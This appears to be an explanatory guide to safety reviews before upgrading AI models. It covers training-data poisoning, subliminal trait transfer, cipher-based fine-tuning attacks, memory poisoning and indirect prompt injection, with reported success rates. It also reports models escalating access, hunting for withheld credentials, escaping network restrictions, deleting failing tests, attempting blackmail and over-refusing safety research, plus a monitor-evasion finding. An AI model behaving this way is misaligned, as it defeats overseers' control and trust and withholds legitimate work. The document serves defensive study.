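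The experiment does not show whether 250 documents would be enough for a much larger model or a more complicated behaviour, such as inserting security flaws into code. But a developer can no longer assume that a large dataset protects its model. If the number of documents needed stays about the same as datasets grow, an attack gets no harder and the reviewer has more text to search.

### Traits hidden in unrelated text

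A poisoned document contains something wrong, but a model can also pass on a trait through data that seems unrelated to that trait, as Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning*.

In one experiment, researchers told a model, the teacher, that it loved owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They removed every output that was not in the required number format, then fine-tuned a second copy of the original model, the student, on the rest. Although its fine-tuning data contained only numbers, the student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before fine-tuning. The researchers repeated the experiment with a teacher that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code, and this time they also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The student still gave misaligned answers to almost 10% of open-ended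 questions, compared with none for the original model.

Neither people who read the data nor AI classifiers could reliably find the trait in it. The transfer depended on the teacher and student having the same, or nearly the same, base model, and it mostly disappeared when they came from different model families.

The mathematics helps to explain this condition. Let Δ be a small change that turned the shared base model into the teacher. Let J be the matrix that converts a small change in the weights into the resulting change in outputs. If the student takes one small training step to reduce its squared error in matching the teacher's outputs, its step is proportional to JᵀJΔ, and so:

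student's step · Δ ∝ |JΔ|² ≥ 0

The dot product measures whether two changes point in similar directions. Since it cannot be negative, the student moves towards the teacher or, at worst, sideways, whatever the training text is about. The argument fails if the student and teacher have different starting weights, because matching the same outputs could then require a very different change. The argument also covers only a small step, so it does not predict how strongly a trait will transfer in a full training run.

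This makes the origin of the data as important to a review as its content. Training an existing model further on outputs from a modified copy of it meets the same-base condition exactly. If the copy later turns out to have a serious flaw, filtering its outputs may not be enough, and discarding them or generating new ones with a different model would be safer. A newly pretrained model is probably less exposed to the hidden signal, though it can still imitate visible habits in old transcripts.

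### Filtering out dangerous knowledge

Filters work better when the unwanted material has a recognisable subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a developer could keep a model from learning about biological threats by removing the relevant documents before pretraining. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered. They used a list of technical terms to flag suspect documents, and in some versions they then used a trained classifier to decide which of those to remove. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

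The filtered models did much worse than unfiltered models on questions about biological threats and about as well on unrelated subjects. The researchers then tried to train the knowledge back in, as an attacker with a copy of the weights might. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text. Methods that suppress knowledge after a model has learned it provided less than a tenth of that resistance.

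However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in their context. A developer who adds web search to such a model may therefore undo much of the protection without changing the weights. Developers also have to filter the data before pretraining, so filtering cannot help with an upgrade that starts from an existing checkpoint. The approach suits biological threats better than threats such as cyberattacks, because a model that writes good software needs much of the knowledge an attacker needs.

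### What inspection can and cannot detect

Anthropic's risk update lists five ways training could produce a misaligned model by accident or through poisoning. It divides them by whether they would leave signs in post-training data, which includes fine-tuning examples and reinforcement learning records.

| Source | How it arises | Signs in post-training data? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct misalignment | Training encourages the bad behaviour itself, for example through a planted backdoor | Yes |
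| Emergent misalignment | Training encourages a narrow and perhaps minor fault, which spreads to other behaviour | Yes, of the narrow fault |
| Pretraining misalignment | The model learns bad behaviour in pretraining and later training does not suppress it enough | No |
| Proxy misalignment | Each example looks harmless, but together they teach the wrong lesson | No |
| Deceptive alignment | The model hides its reasoning and deliberately produces data that looks good | No |

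A "yes" in the table means the evidence exists somewhere in the data, but reviewers may still miss it. A backdoor belongs in the first row, but 250 documents are hard to find among millions. A "no" applies only to post-training data. Reviewers might find the cause of a pretraining problem in the pretraining data, although they would have far more data to search. Anthropic believes pretraining is the root cause of the blackmail that Claude models have sometimes attempted in agent tasks.

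Anthropic expects misalignment from pretraining or proxies to be less severe at current capability levels because it sees no reason for such behaviour to be consistent or strategic. This is less reassuring given Mythos Preview, whose most concerning known behaviour was working around restrictions to finish a task. Anthropic attributes that behaviour mainly to accidental misgeneralisation, which it would not expect to show up directly in training data. Monitoring during training had found some loosely similar reward hacks, but the company did not realise how serious the risk was when it first deployed the model internally.

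### Harmful lessons from harmless examples

*Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley et al., 2025) gives an example of proxy misalignment. The researchers wrote 90 short facts about a person's life and tastes, such as a fondness for Wagner, that matched Adolf Hitler's biography. No single fact was harmful or enough to identify him. A model fine-tuned on these facts took on Hitler's identity and became broadly misaligned, even when asked about other subjects.

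Training adjusts the model until all 90 answers become likely. Learning each fact separately would take 90 small changes, but the model already learned a great deal about Hitler in pretraining, so a single shift towards his identity makes all the answers likely at once. That shift also brings in his other traits. A reviewer who reads the answers one by one has no reason to reject any of them, because the harm comes from their combination and from what the model learned in pretraining.

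The same study produced backdoors whose trigger never appeared in the training data. The researchers trained a model on the goals of the benevolent Terminator from the later films. When they told it the year was 1984, the setting of the first film, it adopted the murderous goals of the original character. Searching the data for a suspicious phrase would have found nothing, because the model inferred both the trigger and the behaviour from its knowledge of the films.

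Something similar can happen by accident in ordinary training. Anthropic found that one of its models was refusing too many legitimate requests for help with AI safety research, and traced this to an imbalance between datasets meant to teach safe behaviour in agent tasks. The imbalance had led the model to refuse prompts written in a certain style. A model can learn a wrong rule this way even if every individual example is correct. Anthropic fixed the problem by rebalancing the datasets.

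### Auditing the data and the model together

If harm can come from a combination of examples, reviewers can examine the dataset as a whole and compare the model before and after training on it. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) applies this approach to fine-tuning services, where customers upload data and receive a customised model.

Their auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4. It could read individual training examples, get a summary of the whole dataset, question both versions of the model, run code and measure how often a model complied with harmful requests. It then gave a risk score from 0 to 10. The researchers tested it on eight attacks and five harmless fine-tuning jobs, and audited each one 20 times with every set of tools. They chose attacks that got past ordinary content filters. In one, only 1% of the examples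 were harmful. Another used numbers from a misaligned teacher, as in the subliminal learning experiment.

Some fine-tuning attacks taught the model a cipher so that it would answer harmful questions only in code. Questioning the fine-tuned model in plain English therefore revealed little. The auditor worked out the cipher by reading a few training examples, then used it to ask the original and fine-tuned models a harmful question. The original model couldn't interpret the question, but the fine-tuned model answered it.

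The results below show the share of attack audits that the agent flagged. The researchers set the score threshold to allow false alarms in 1% of audits of harmless jobs.

| What the auditor could do | Attacks detected |
|---|---|
| Question the models | 1.4% |
| Read training examples | 23.1% |
| Both | 20.3% |
| Both, and run a test for harmful answers adapted to the data | 47.7% |
| All of these, with summaries of the full dataset and the ability to run code | 56.2% |

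The best detection rate, 56.2% at a 1% false-alarm rate, rests on very little data. With five harmless jobs audited 20 times each, 1% is a single audit. Removing only the ability to run code cut detection to 4.2%, yet at a 5% false-alarm rate both versions detected about 60%. One or two unusually high scores for harmless jobs probably explain most of the difference at 1%. The broader pattern, that adapting the tests to the training data helped at strict thresholds, is more convincing.

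Combining several audits also helped. A single auditor that could only inspect training examples and question the models caught 5.6% of attacks at a threshold that produced no false alarms. When another agent reviewed the reports of ten auditors and investigated further, the detection rate rose to 49.4%.

Even a 1% false-alarm rate could be a burden for a company that runs a fine-tuning service. If 10 out of 10,000 jobs were malicious, an auditor with the best detection rates in the study would catch five or six of them and wrongly flag about 100 harmless jobs, so about one flag in 20 would be real. A developer auditing its own upgrade has an easier task because it can investigate every flag. But it would gain little by accepting more false alarms, since the best version of the auditor still missed about 40% of attacks at a 5% false-alarm rate.

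Some false alarms were useful. One benign job trained a model in Kashmiri, a language with little training data, and the model then occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests. The researchers counted this as a false alarm because nobody had intended the failures, but a pre-upgrade review should catch accidental damage too.

The auditor caught every type of attack at least some of the time. Reading a few random examples tended to miss the attack in which 1% of examples were harmful, but summarising the full dataset exposed it. Subliminal learning was the hardest to detect. When the auditor flagged it, it often did so for the wrong reason, mistaking the instruction to reply only with numbers for an attempt to get round the model's safeguards.

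This partly addresses the problem of harmless-looking examples. A summary of the whole dataset could reveal that 90 facts describe one person, and a comparison of the two models could show a change in behaviour that the data doesn't explain. Anthropic also expects progress in methods that compare the internal workings of two models or trace a behaviour back to the examples that caused it. An attacker could respond by using data that the auditor cannot understand, or by adding text meant to convince it that the dataset is safe. Egler and colleagues failed to distract their auditor in this way, but warn that a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

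## Stored memories, documents and access rights

Training data affects a system only through the model's weights, but an agent also reads stored text directly while it works, including notes from earlier sessions, shared documents, emails and tool results. Reviewers can read and change this material without retraining the model. However, it may change every day, and people outside the company can often add to it.

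### Listing the stores and who can write to them

The inspection begins with a list of every place the system can read from or write to. Memory and document search are obvious entries. Developers more easily forget standing instructions, temporary folders, tool descriptions, old logs and accounts on other services. For each one, reviewers record who can add text, what the system can do there and any problem they find. For the small firm's assistant, the list might look like this:

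| Store or connection | Who can add text | What the assistant can do | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | The manager | Read | Nobody has checked them since the last model |
| Memory notes | The assistant | Read and write | Some have no recorded source |
| Shared folders | All staff | Read and write | One file contains an administrator password |
| Supplier emails | Anyone who knows the address | Read | Outsiders can put text in front of the assistant |
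| Accounts software | Accounts staff and the assistant | File invoices, request changes | The administrator login bypasses the two-person rule |

For the column on who can add text, reviewers need to trace each store back to its original sources. Only the assistant writes to its memory, but suppliers can still influence it because the assistant makes notes about what it reads, including their emails. *MemPoison* (2026), a test of ten agents with persistent memory, found that harmful entries did more damage when they arrived through other agents or tool results than through the user's own messages.

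### How stored text can act as an instruction

Before a model replies, the software around it joins the standing instructions, the user's request and any retrieved text into one input. The developer can label the parts, but the labels don't force the model to treat one part as a command and another as information. The model has learned to make that distinction, and it sometimes gets it wrong. If an invoice contains a sentence asking for a copy of the supplier list, the assistant may send one as though its user had asked. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang call this indirect prompt injection, in which malicious instructions reach the model through outside content such as a document, web page or tool result.

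Memory poisoning can have the same effect after a delay. An attacker gets the agent to save a false note, and a later session reads it when the original document is no longer there. By then it looks like any other note about the user. Unlike poisoned training data, a poisoned note does not change the weights, so deleting every copy of it removes the problem.

Stored text can also be dangerous without an attacker. Suppose an employee once told the assistant to skip an approval check during an outage, and the assistant saved this as a general rule. If the old model never worked out how to skip the check, the note could start causing harm after an upgrade to a model that can.

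### Experiments on poisoned memory

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, tested six models on 700 combinations of a document and a false memory that an attacker might want to plant. The documents included news articles, legal filings and code. To succeed, an attack had to get through three stages:

chance of success ≈ chance of saving × chance of retrieving × chance of acting on it

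The results below are for false memories meant to change an agent's actions, such as how it handles files. The models selected what to save, and a separate model selected which memories to retrieve. The last two columns cover later tasks on a related subject.

| Model | Saved the false memory | Retrieved it later | Acted on it once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 98% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 96% | 79% |
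| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 88.5% | 95% | 80% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0% | 95% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 95% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 94% | 60% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 looks by far the safest because it rarely saved the false memory. Multiplying its three rates gives a success rate of about 4%. But a candidate model may inherit a memory store in which a less careful predecessor has already saved a false memory. In that case only the last two rates matter, and for Sonnet 4.6 they give a success rate of 0.94 × 0.60 ≈ 56%.

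On unrelated tasks, the full attack succeeded at most 5% of the time, so reviewers who test random tasks are unlikely to notice a planted memory. They have a better chance if they read the memory store first and write tasks on the subjects they find there.

One defence, a simple instruction not to save memories from outside content, did little for GPT-5.5, which still saved 82.5% of the false memories about actions. An automatically optimised version of the instruction reduced this to 2%. When the researchers adapted the attack to that version, the rate rose from 2% to 7% for GPT-5.5 and from 2.5% to 37.5% for Kimi K2.6. All these defences try to stop the model from saving new memories, so they would not help with a memory store that is already poisoned.

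High success rates in this field call for some caution. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) points out that an earlier study, which reported planting memories more than 95% of the time, had largely used idealised or controlled settings. Pulipaka and colleagues partly addressed this concern by trying some of their attacks on the public versions of ChatGPT and Claude, and 24 of 25 attempts planted the memory on each. Because they chose attacks that had already worked in the laboratory, this result shows that the problem exists in real products but not how often an attack would succeed.

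In *MemPoison*, poisoned memory moved answers towards the attacker's target in 55–67% of cases, although the same agents completed 91–97% of tasks correctly without it. A good score on ordinary tasks is therefore weak evidence that an agent can resist poisoned memory. *AgentCanary* (2026) found that most of the models it tested were vulnerable to memories planted in advance, including some that still completed their tasks well.

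*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) concludes that configuring agents to save and retrieve more helps them with long tasks but gives attackers more opportunities. It also concludes that existing defences against prompt injection only partly cover memory.

### Whether stronger models follow planted text more often

*Silent Egress* (2026) argues that stronger models could help an attacker because they use tools more reliably, follow instructions more closely, read more text at once and carry out longer plans. Its experiments used a small open model, so they did not test this argument on larger commercial models. However, a stronger model might also be better at recognising suspicious instructions, and developers increasingly train models to resist them.

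Researchers have compared older and newer models on this, with mixed results. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *INFUSE*, hid harmful instructions in files, settings and other text that agents met during 40 computing tasks. They tested 19 models and used an AI judge to decide whether the hidden text had influenced each agent's actions. These comparisons come from their results:

| Older and newer model | Older: attacks that worked | Newer: attacks that worked | Attack runs, older and newer |
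|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-5 | 16.8% | 26.3% | 1,599 and 1,599 |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 | 26.3% | 12.6% | 1,599 and 1,599 |
| Claude 3 Haiku and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.5% | 8.4% | 519 and 1,800 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview | 17.6% | 41.9% | 706 and 599 |

The Claude and Gemini comparisons are less reliable because the models in each pair faced different numbers of attacks. The drop from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 was also smaller, from 25.8% to 19.6%, when the researchers used automatic checks for concrete damage instead of the judge.

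Comparing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-5 fits the idea that limited ability can protect a model from attacks. Without an attack, GPT-3.5 Turbo completed 17.5% of the tasks and GPT-5 completed 92.5%. By the automatic checks, attacks succeeded more than three times as often on GPT-5 as on GPT-3.5 Turbo. But greater ability doesn't have to mean greater danger, since GPT-5.4 completed just as many tasks as GPT-5 and was harder to attack.

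GPT-5 often treated the hidden instructions as a necessary part of the job and carried them out alongside the user's task. It completed that task in 94.3% of the runs with an attack, so a reviewer who checked only whether the task was done would have found almost nothing wrong.

Older results from Google were also mixed. According to its *Gemini 2.5* report (2025), two kinds of attack worked less well on Gemini 2.0 Flash than on 1.5 Flash, while a third, which used creative scenarios, worked better. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) warns that a more capable model is not necessarily more secure. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition with more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models. Attackers succeeded between 0.5% and 8.5% of the time, depending on the model, and the paper found that the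 model's family and training mattered more than its general ability.

These experiments used attacks that researchers or competitors had written for the purpose. Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) tested the closest case to an inherited memory in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*. In half the pairs they tested, a different model acted on a harmful note at least as often as the model that had written it. None of the studies followed a working system's accumulated memories and documents through an upgrade, so the claim that a forgotten line in an old store will start to have an effect under a new model is an inference. Developers can test it on their own systems.

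### Secrets, personal data and old instructions

After listing the stores, reviewers search them for passwords, access keys, personal data and instructions that no longer apply. Software can find access keys with a standard format, but it may miss a password written out in an ordinary sentence. A model asked to look for anything that could give access to another system should find more of these passwords.

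Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview gives a good reason to start the review with credentials. When the model lacked credentials it needed for a task, such as a Slack login, it sometimes searched for them among the resources available to it. In some incidents, earlier versions obtained credentials that Anthropic had deliberately withheld. Anthropic believes the model was trying to finish its assigned tasks and had no hidden goal.

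Anthropic found attempts to get around restrictions, including credential searches, in less than 0.01% of the responses it monitored in internal use. Even at a rate of 0.01%, a test of 1,000 ordinary responses would have about a 90% chance of containing no attempts. Anthropic found that attempts were most common when the model lacked the access it needed or when a fault blocked the task. Testers should therefore set tasks that the model cannot complete with the access it has, and see whether it stops and asks.

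An owner who deletes a password from a file should also change it, so that any copies left in backups, emails or the agent's own notes stop working. Standing instructions are a bad place for secrets. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang advise developers to assume that outsiders may be able to extract the instructions.

Reviewers need to check personal data in each place the system keeps it. Removing a medical record from the training data does not stop a search tool from finding the same record in a shared folder. Reviewers can delete personal data that the task does not need and restrict access to the rest.

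Old instructions are harder to search for because they often look sensible. One way to find them is to require a date and a named owner for every standing rule, including those in the agent's memory. If a rule has no owner, someone with authority over the task should confirm or delete it. Some old rules may still be safeguards, so it is worth finding out why a rule exists before removing it.

### Removing access the task does not need

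A new assistant can expose old mistakes in access rights. Microsoft 365 Copilot, which is built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs, answers questions using a company's files, emails and chats. It shows employees only what they already have permission to open, including anything they were given access to by mistake.

Many companies have given too many people access to their files. Suppose a manager once accidentally shared a folder of salary reviews with the whole company. For years nobody finds it, because nobody knows where to look. After the company installs Copilot, an employee asks what their teammates earn and gets an answer with figures from the folder. The permissions haven't changed, but Copilot has made the files easy to find.

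Microsoft advises companies to deal with this before they give Copilot to all their staff. The review it recommends has roughly these steps:

1. Run reports on SharePoint, the service that holds most shared files, to find sites that are open to very large groups or contain sensitive material.
2. Ask the owner of each site to check who has access and remove anyone who does not need it.
3. Limit the most sensitive sites to a named group, or hide them from Copilot and company-wide search until their owners have finished.
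4. Label confidential files so that the software can apply stricter rules to them, and archive or delete sites that nobody uses.
5. Run the reports again regularly, because employees keep sharing new files.

It makes sense to involve the site owners, since a central IT department often can't tell who needs a particular folder. But a busy owner may approve a long list of names without reading it. Hiding a site is only a temporary measure. It keeps the files out of search results, but anyone who already has permission and knows the address can still open them.

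Copilot's rule of using each employee's own permissions avoids another problem. Many agents work through a single account with broad rights. An employee who is not allowed to see salaries could then ask the agent, which is. Security specialists call this the confused deputy problem, because a program with authority uses it for someone who lacks it. A safer rule for each task is:

access = what the user is allowed to do ∩ what the task requires

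If a director asks the assistant to summarise a report, the assistant should be able to read that report, but not to make payments just because the director can. Logs of past use can help reviewers find permissions the assistant has never needed. Reviewers can also separate permission to read from permission to write, and require a person's approval for actions that are hard to undo.

An upgrade makes this review more urgent because more capable models tend to get more access. Anthropic notes that a more capable model can make productive use of more freedom and more powerful tools, which gives people an incentive to supervise it less closely. The company considered Mythos Preview better behaved than its predecessors, but thought it probably posed more misalignment risk than any model it had released before.

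Removing access can also cause problems, since Mythos Preview tried to get around restrictions most often when it lacked access. If a developer removes a permission but leaves a usable password nearby, a persistent model may find the password. Reviewers should remove these other means of access along with the permission, and give the agent an easy way to request access it needs.

### Setting aside entries of unknown origin

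Some memory entries will have no record of who or what caused them. Reviewers can move these to a separate store that the agent does not read, then restore an entry once someone has confirmed it. This loses less than deleting them and keeps the evidence if one turns out to be an attack. It works better if the system attaches a source, a date and the name of the model to every new entry.

Reviewers who read entries one at a time can miss an attack spread across several of them. Some attacks in *MemPoison* worked only if the agent retrieved several planted entries together, each of which looked plausible alone. Reviewers can group entries by subject and look for advice that becomes dangerous in combination, such as one note about where to send files and another about which files to include.

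Automatic scanning probably works better on documents than on memories. The best scanner Pulipaka and colleagues tried located planted text in documents very accurately. But the text that causes an assistant to save a false memory may stay in the document, while the memory contains only a short statement about the user's preferences. Reviewers may learn more from the source of such a memory than from its wording. A note that the user wants all exported files sent to a particular address is suspicious if it came from a web page, but may be fine if the user typed it.

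### Testing the candidate on a copy

Reviewers should next test the candidate on a copy of the cleaned stores, before it gets access to the live ones. The copy needs realistic files and memories, but its passwords should be fakes that raise an alarm when used. Payments, emails and other outgoing actions should go to a simulated service. Reviewers can then give the old model and the candidate the same tasks, including some with harmless planted instructions, and compare what they do.

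The copy should use the same scaffolding as the real system. Nguyen and colleagues took attacks that had worked in their simple test set-up and tried them in the coding tools Claude Code and Codex CLI, where only 22.4% worked again. Some of this drop may be due to chance, because the researchers selected attacks that had already succeeded once. Even so, relying on a published success rate for a system with different tools and labels would be unwise.

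If the candidate follows planted instructions, the developer can add a defence and repeat the test. Nguyen and colleagues compared defences on a set of especially vulnerable tasks, where 58.2% of attacks succeeded with no defence. Explicit instructions to ignore commands in outside content reduced the success rate to 14.3%, labels showing the source of each piece of text reduced it to about 26%, and two filters designed for chat safety reduced it to about 44%. The instructions also made one model noticeably worse at its ordinary tasks, so the developer needs to measure both attack success and ordinary task performance.

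Reviewers can use the same copy to test whether the candidate still understands the old memories. Goyal and Ray found that a 20-question check predicted accuracy on the remaining questions with an average error of about 10 percentage points. That is accurate enough to justify stopping an obviously bad upgrade, but not to justify approving one.

Document search needs its own check if the upgrade replaces the embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers used to find passages with similar meanings. In Goyal and Ray's tests, rebuilding the whole index with a newer embedding model raised accuracy by 11.90 percentage points. Rebuilding only half of it raised accuracy by 4.96 points, and the system gave no error message. A half-finished update could mislead reviewers, because the candidate may seem to ignore a dangerous document that the search failed to find.

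Even a good copy does not reproduce everything. Anthropic admits that its automated tests could not easily imitate long sessions on networked computers, where Mythos Preview's worst behaviour occurred. Reviewers can make tests more realistic by running some sessions for as long as real ones and using memories built up over months.

### Wiping memory or keeping it

A developer could avoid much of this work by deleting the agent's memory before the upgrade. This would remove planted notes, outdated rules and unnecessary personal data, along with any habits of the old model preserved in its notes. Deletion may be the best choice for an agent that handles separate short tasks.

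An agent with long-running work would lose much more, including its records of unfinished tasks, users' preferences and the reasons for earlier decisions. It might also lose useful warnings, such as a note that a certain supplier's emails are fraudulent. Investigators would lose evidence too, since old notes, like logs, can help them work out when an attack began and what the agent treated as true at the time.

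Wiping the memory doesn't remove the source of a bad note. If a malicious document is still in a shared folder, the new model may read it and save the same note again. The developer should therefore clean the documents before wiping the memory.

Developers who keep only the agent's notes and delete the full history may be unable to adapt those notes for a new model. Goyal and Ray tried to repair notes written by one model so that another could use them as well as its own. When they worked from the notes alone, none of the 48 attempts in either direction reached 90% of the accuracy that the new model achieved with its own notes, because the notes lacked the necessary facts. When they used the full original history, 34 of 48 attempts succeeded in one direction, at a typical cost of about $0.76 each. None succeeded in the other direction, because the model reached its output limit before it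 finished.

The full history is therefore valuable, but it is also the most sensitive data to keep. It may contain private conversations and passwords that the notes left out, as well as the original malicious text. A model that rebuilds its notes from this history could poison its own memory again, so reviewers need to inspect the history first and check the new notes afterwards.

A reasonable compromise is to save the old memory and history in an archive that the agent cannot read, then start the candidate with only the entries that reviewers have approved. If the company's privacy rules allow it to keep the history, Goyal and Ray recommend encrypting it, limiting who can open it and setting a deletion date. The archive also lets the developer restore the old memory if it has to return to the previous model. The small firm might need none of this if its assistant has only a few dozen notes,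 because someone can read them all in an afternoon.

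## Reading and replaying past transcripts

Transcripts of past sessions record what a model received, what it wrote and which tools it used. Reviewers can read them to learn how that model behaved, or replay them by giving the candidate model the start of an old session and watching how it continues. Reading is simpler, but it doesn't show how the candidate behaves. Replaying does, but only in situations its predecessor encountered.

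### Reading transcripts from training

By the time a candidate is ready for review, it usually has a long record of its own, because reinforcement learning makes it attempt a great many tasks. Anthropic calls this the most abundant source of data on a new model's behaviour. It reviewed the training of Claude Mythos Preview in four steps:

1. It sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from across much of the training process.
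2. Tools that ran on Claude Opus 4.6, the previous model, summarised each transcript, condensing long ones in stages.
3. The tools rated every summary for how surprising or concerning the behaviour was.
4. Several researchers read summaries and related transcripts at many points during training.

The review produced these rates:

| Behaviour | Share of training episodes |
|---|---|
| Gained more access than the task allowed after being blocked | about 0.2% |
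| Tried to get around network restrictions and reach the internet | about 0.05% |
| Succeeded in reaching the internet | about 0.01% |

The first row includes episodes where the model recovered information that the task had deliberately hidden. Telling the model not to do such things did not always stop it. The network attempts were a form of reward hacking, since the model was looking for data that would let it skip the assigned work, and about one in five succeeded. The model used the same technique in a separate test that explicitly asked it to find a way out of a restricted computer.

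A person who read 100 random transcripts would have about an 18% chance of seeing at least one case of the most common behaviour in the table. At the same rate, a sample of 300,000 would contain about 600 cases, which is enough to study what triggers the behaviour.

The review also found milder faults, such as deleting a failing test instead of fixing the program, inventing missing input data and citing sources that the model had not consulted. Anthropic saw no clear case of deception unrelated to the task, and no sign of an unexpected, consistent goal.

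Because one Claude model summarised and rated the behaviour of another, its summaries could omit a crucial line, or a misaligned rater could hide its successor's misbehaviour. Anthropic considers such collusion unlikely. Its researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts from training and automated behaviour tests by hand. They chose a substantial minority of these at random, by keyword or in other ways that did not depend on a model's ratings, and found few important problems that the model had missed.

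That is useful evidence about common problems but weak evidence about rare ones. Suppose the researchers spent 50 hours reading, at five minutes a transcript, and chose a third of the transcripts at random. They would have read 200 random transcripts. At a rate of 0.2%, they would expect to find fewer than one case of the model escalating its access. If the tools had missed half of these cases, the researchers probably would not have noticed.

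### Rates from internal use

Once Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview, another set of automated monitors read the transcripts afterwards. Anthropic reports these rates per completion (a single output from the model). Most of the incidents involved earlier versions.

| Behaviour | Share of monitored completions |
|---|---|
| Tried to get around a restriction | less than 0.01% |
| Started another agent with looser permissions than the user probably intended | less than 0.01% |
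| Behaved in a clearly dishonest way | less than 0.0002% |
| Put confidential material on a web page that outsiders could open | less than 0.0002% |

It is tempting to set 0.2% in training beside 0.01% in use and conclude that the behaviour became at least 20 times rarer. The figures don't support this, because one episode may contain many completions. If a session has n completions and each has the same independent chance p of containing an attempt, then:

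share of sessions with at least one attempt = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.01% and n = 50, the result is about 0.5%, which is higher than the training figure. This is only an illustration, because the real p was below 0.01% and attempts probably cluster in a few difficult sessions. The tasks and monitors also differed between the two settings. To find out whether training had reduced the behaviour, Anthropic would need to count whole sessions in both settings and compare similar tasks.

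The rates also depend on what the monitors read and how much they caught. According to Anthropic, one monitor covered all completions with written reasoning from the most common agent set-ups for most internal users. It also covered a small sample of other use. A second monitor read prompts and completions together for a sample of the traffic. Further filters removed common false alarms, and researchers then read about 50 sessions a week. In a test, the first monitor caught 72% of invented examples of misaligned reasoning about high-stakes work.

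A METR staff member also spent three weeks attacking the monitoring and found a strategy that the monitoring almost never caught. Anthropic thinks the model is unlikely to exploit the known weaknesses unless the prompt describes them. Anthropic's monitors found only unsubtle attempts to get around restrictions, and many of those failed. The low rates are therefore stronger evidence about careless behaviour than about behaviour that a model is deliberately hiding.

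### What a good record says about the next model

Developers also use the record of earlier models to argue that a new one is probably safe. Anthropic makes this argument about coherent hidden goals, meaning goals that a model pursues consistently across many situations. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Earlier models, including Opus 4.6, were not capable of hiding such goals reliably across a huge volume of use.
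2. If they had been pursuing harmful goals, people would have seen warning signs, and nobody has.
3. Anthropic's way of developing models therefore tends to produce models without such goals.
4. Mythos Preview came from a broadly similar process, so it probably has none either.

The fourth step is the one that a capability upgrade can weaken. The capability gap between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 was larger than the gaps between earlier models and their predecessors, so Anthropic gave the argument less weight than in previous reports. It still counted the argument as some evidence, but ranked it last of three reasons for confidence in the training process, behind its monitoring of training data and its search for environments that reward power-seeking.

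The second step also has exceptions. A model might behave well for months after release to avoid getting caught. Anthropic finds this very unlikely for models no more capable than Opus 4.6, because it would expect clumsier failures to have appeared first. Poisoned data is another exception, since it could change one model's behaviour while the process otherwise stayed the same.

The first step will probably get weaker over time, because as models become better at concealment, a clean record from one generation becomes less reliable evidence about the next.

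Mythos Preview's actual problem was recklessness on difficult tasks, which none of the above addresses. Anthropic notes that Opus 4.6 could also work around obstacles in concerning ways, and the extra danger came mainly from Mythos Preview's greater ability. An old model's failed attempt to get past a restriction therefore deserves as much attention in a pre-upgrade review as a successful one.

### Replaying known incidents

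Reviewers can test whether a candidate model has the same fault as an earlier one by starting it from the point where the earlier model went wrong. Anthropic did this with transcripts of internal sessions in Claude Code, its coding agent, in which Opus 4.6 or a version of Mythos Preview had taken a destructive action, such as deleting files or stopping jobs without permission. It cut each transcript just before that action and had both models generate one next action. Another model then judged whether the new action was destructive.

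Mythos Preview was less destructive than Opus 4.6 on both models' transcripts, but how much less depended heavily on which model had written them. Both models acted destructively less than half the time, even at points where a model had already done so. A single replay of an incident without destructive behaviour is therefore poor evidence that the fault is gone, so reviewers should generate many continuations from each point.

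Replays of this kind are also biased in favour of the candidate. Anthropic points out that a new model with equally bad habits would look better than the old one if those habits appeared in different situations. The method works like a software regression test, which checks that an old bug has not returned. To find new faults, reviewers need openings chosen regardless of whether something had gone wrong.

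### Deployment simulation step by step

Deployment simulation uses a random sample of ordinary conversations instead. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), gives the fullest account. OpenAI has started to use the method alongside targeted tests and other checks before release, according to its *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

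Call the model already in use Y and the candidate X. The procedure is:

1. **Sample openings.** The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with Y. They keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
2. **Generate replies.** X writes the next reply to each opening, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
3. **Look for new faults.** An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
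4. **Freeze the graders.** The researchers add any important new faults to their list and fix the instructions that a grading model will use to recognise each one.
5. **Predict rates.** The graders count how often each fault appears in the replies. The developer can use the results in deciding whether to release X.
6. **Compare after release.** The same graders run on real conversations with X, and the researchers check the predictions.

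For a fault c, the two rates to compare are:

predicted rate, r_c(X → Y) = share of X's replies to Y's openings that the grader marks as c

realised rate, r_c(X) = share of X's real replies after release that the grader marks as c

Freezing the graders prevents a developer from making a forecast look good by changing the definition of a fault after seeing the results. A frozen grader can still be wrong. If it misses the same faults before and after release, the forecast will look accurate even though the predicted and observed fault rates are both too low.

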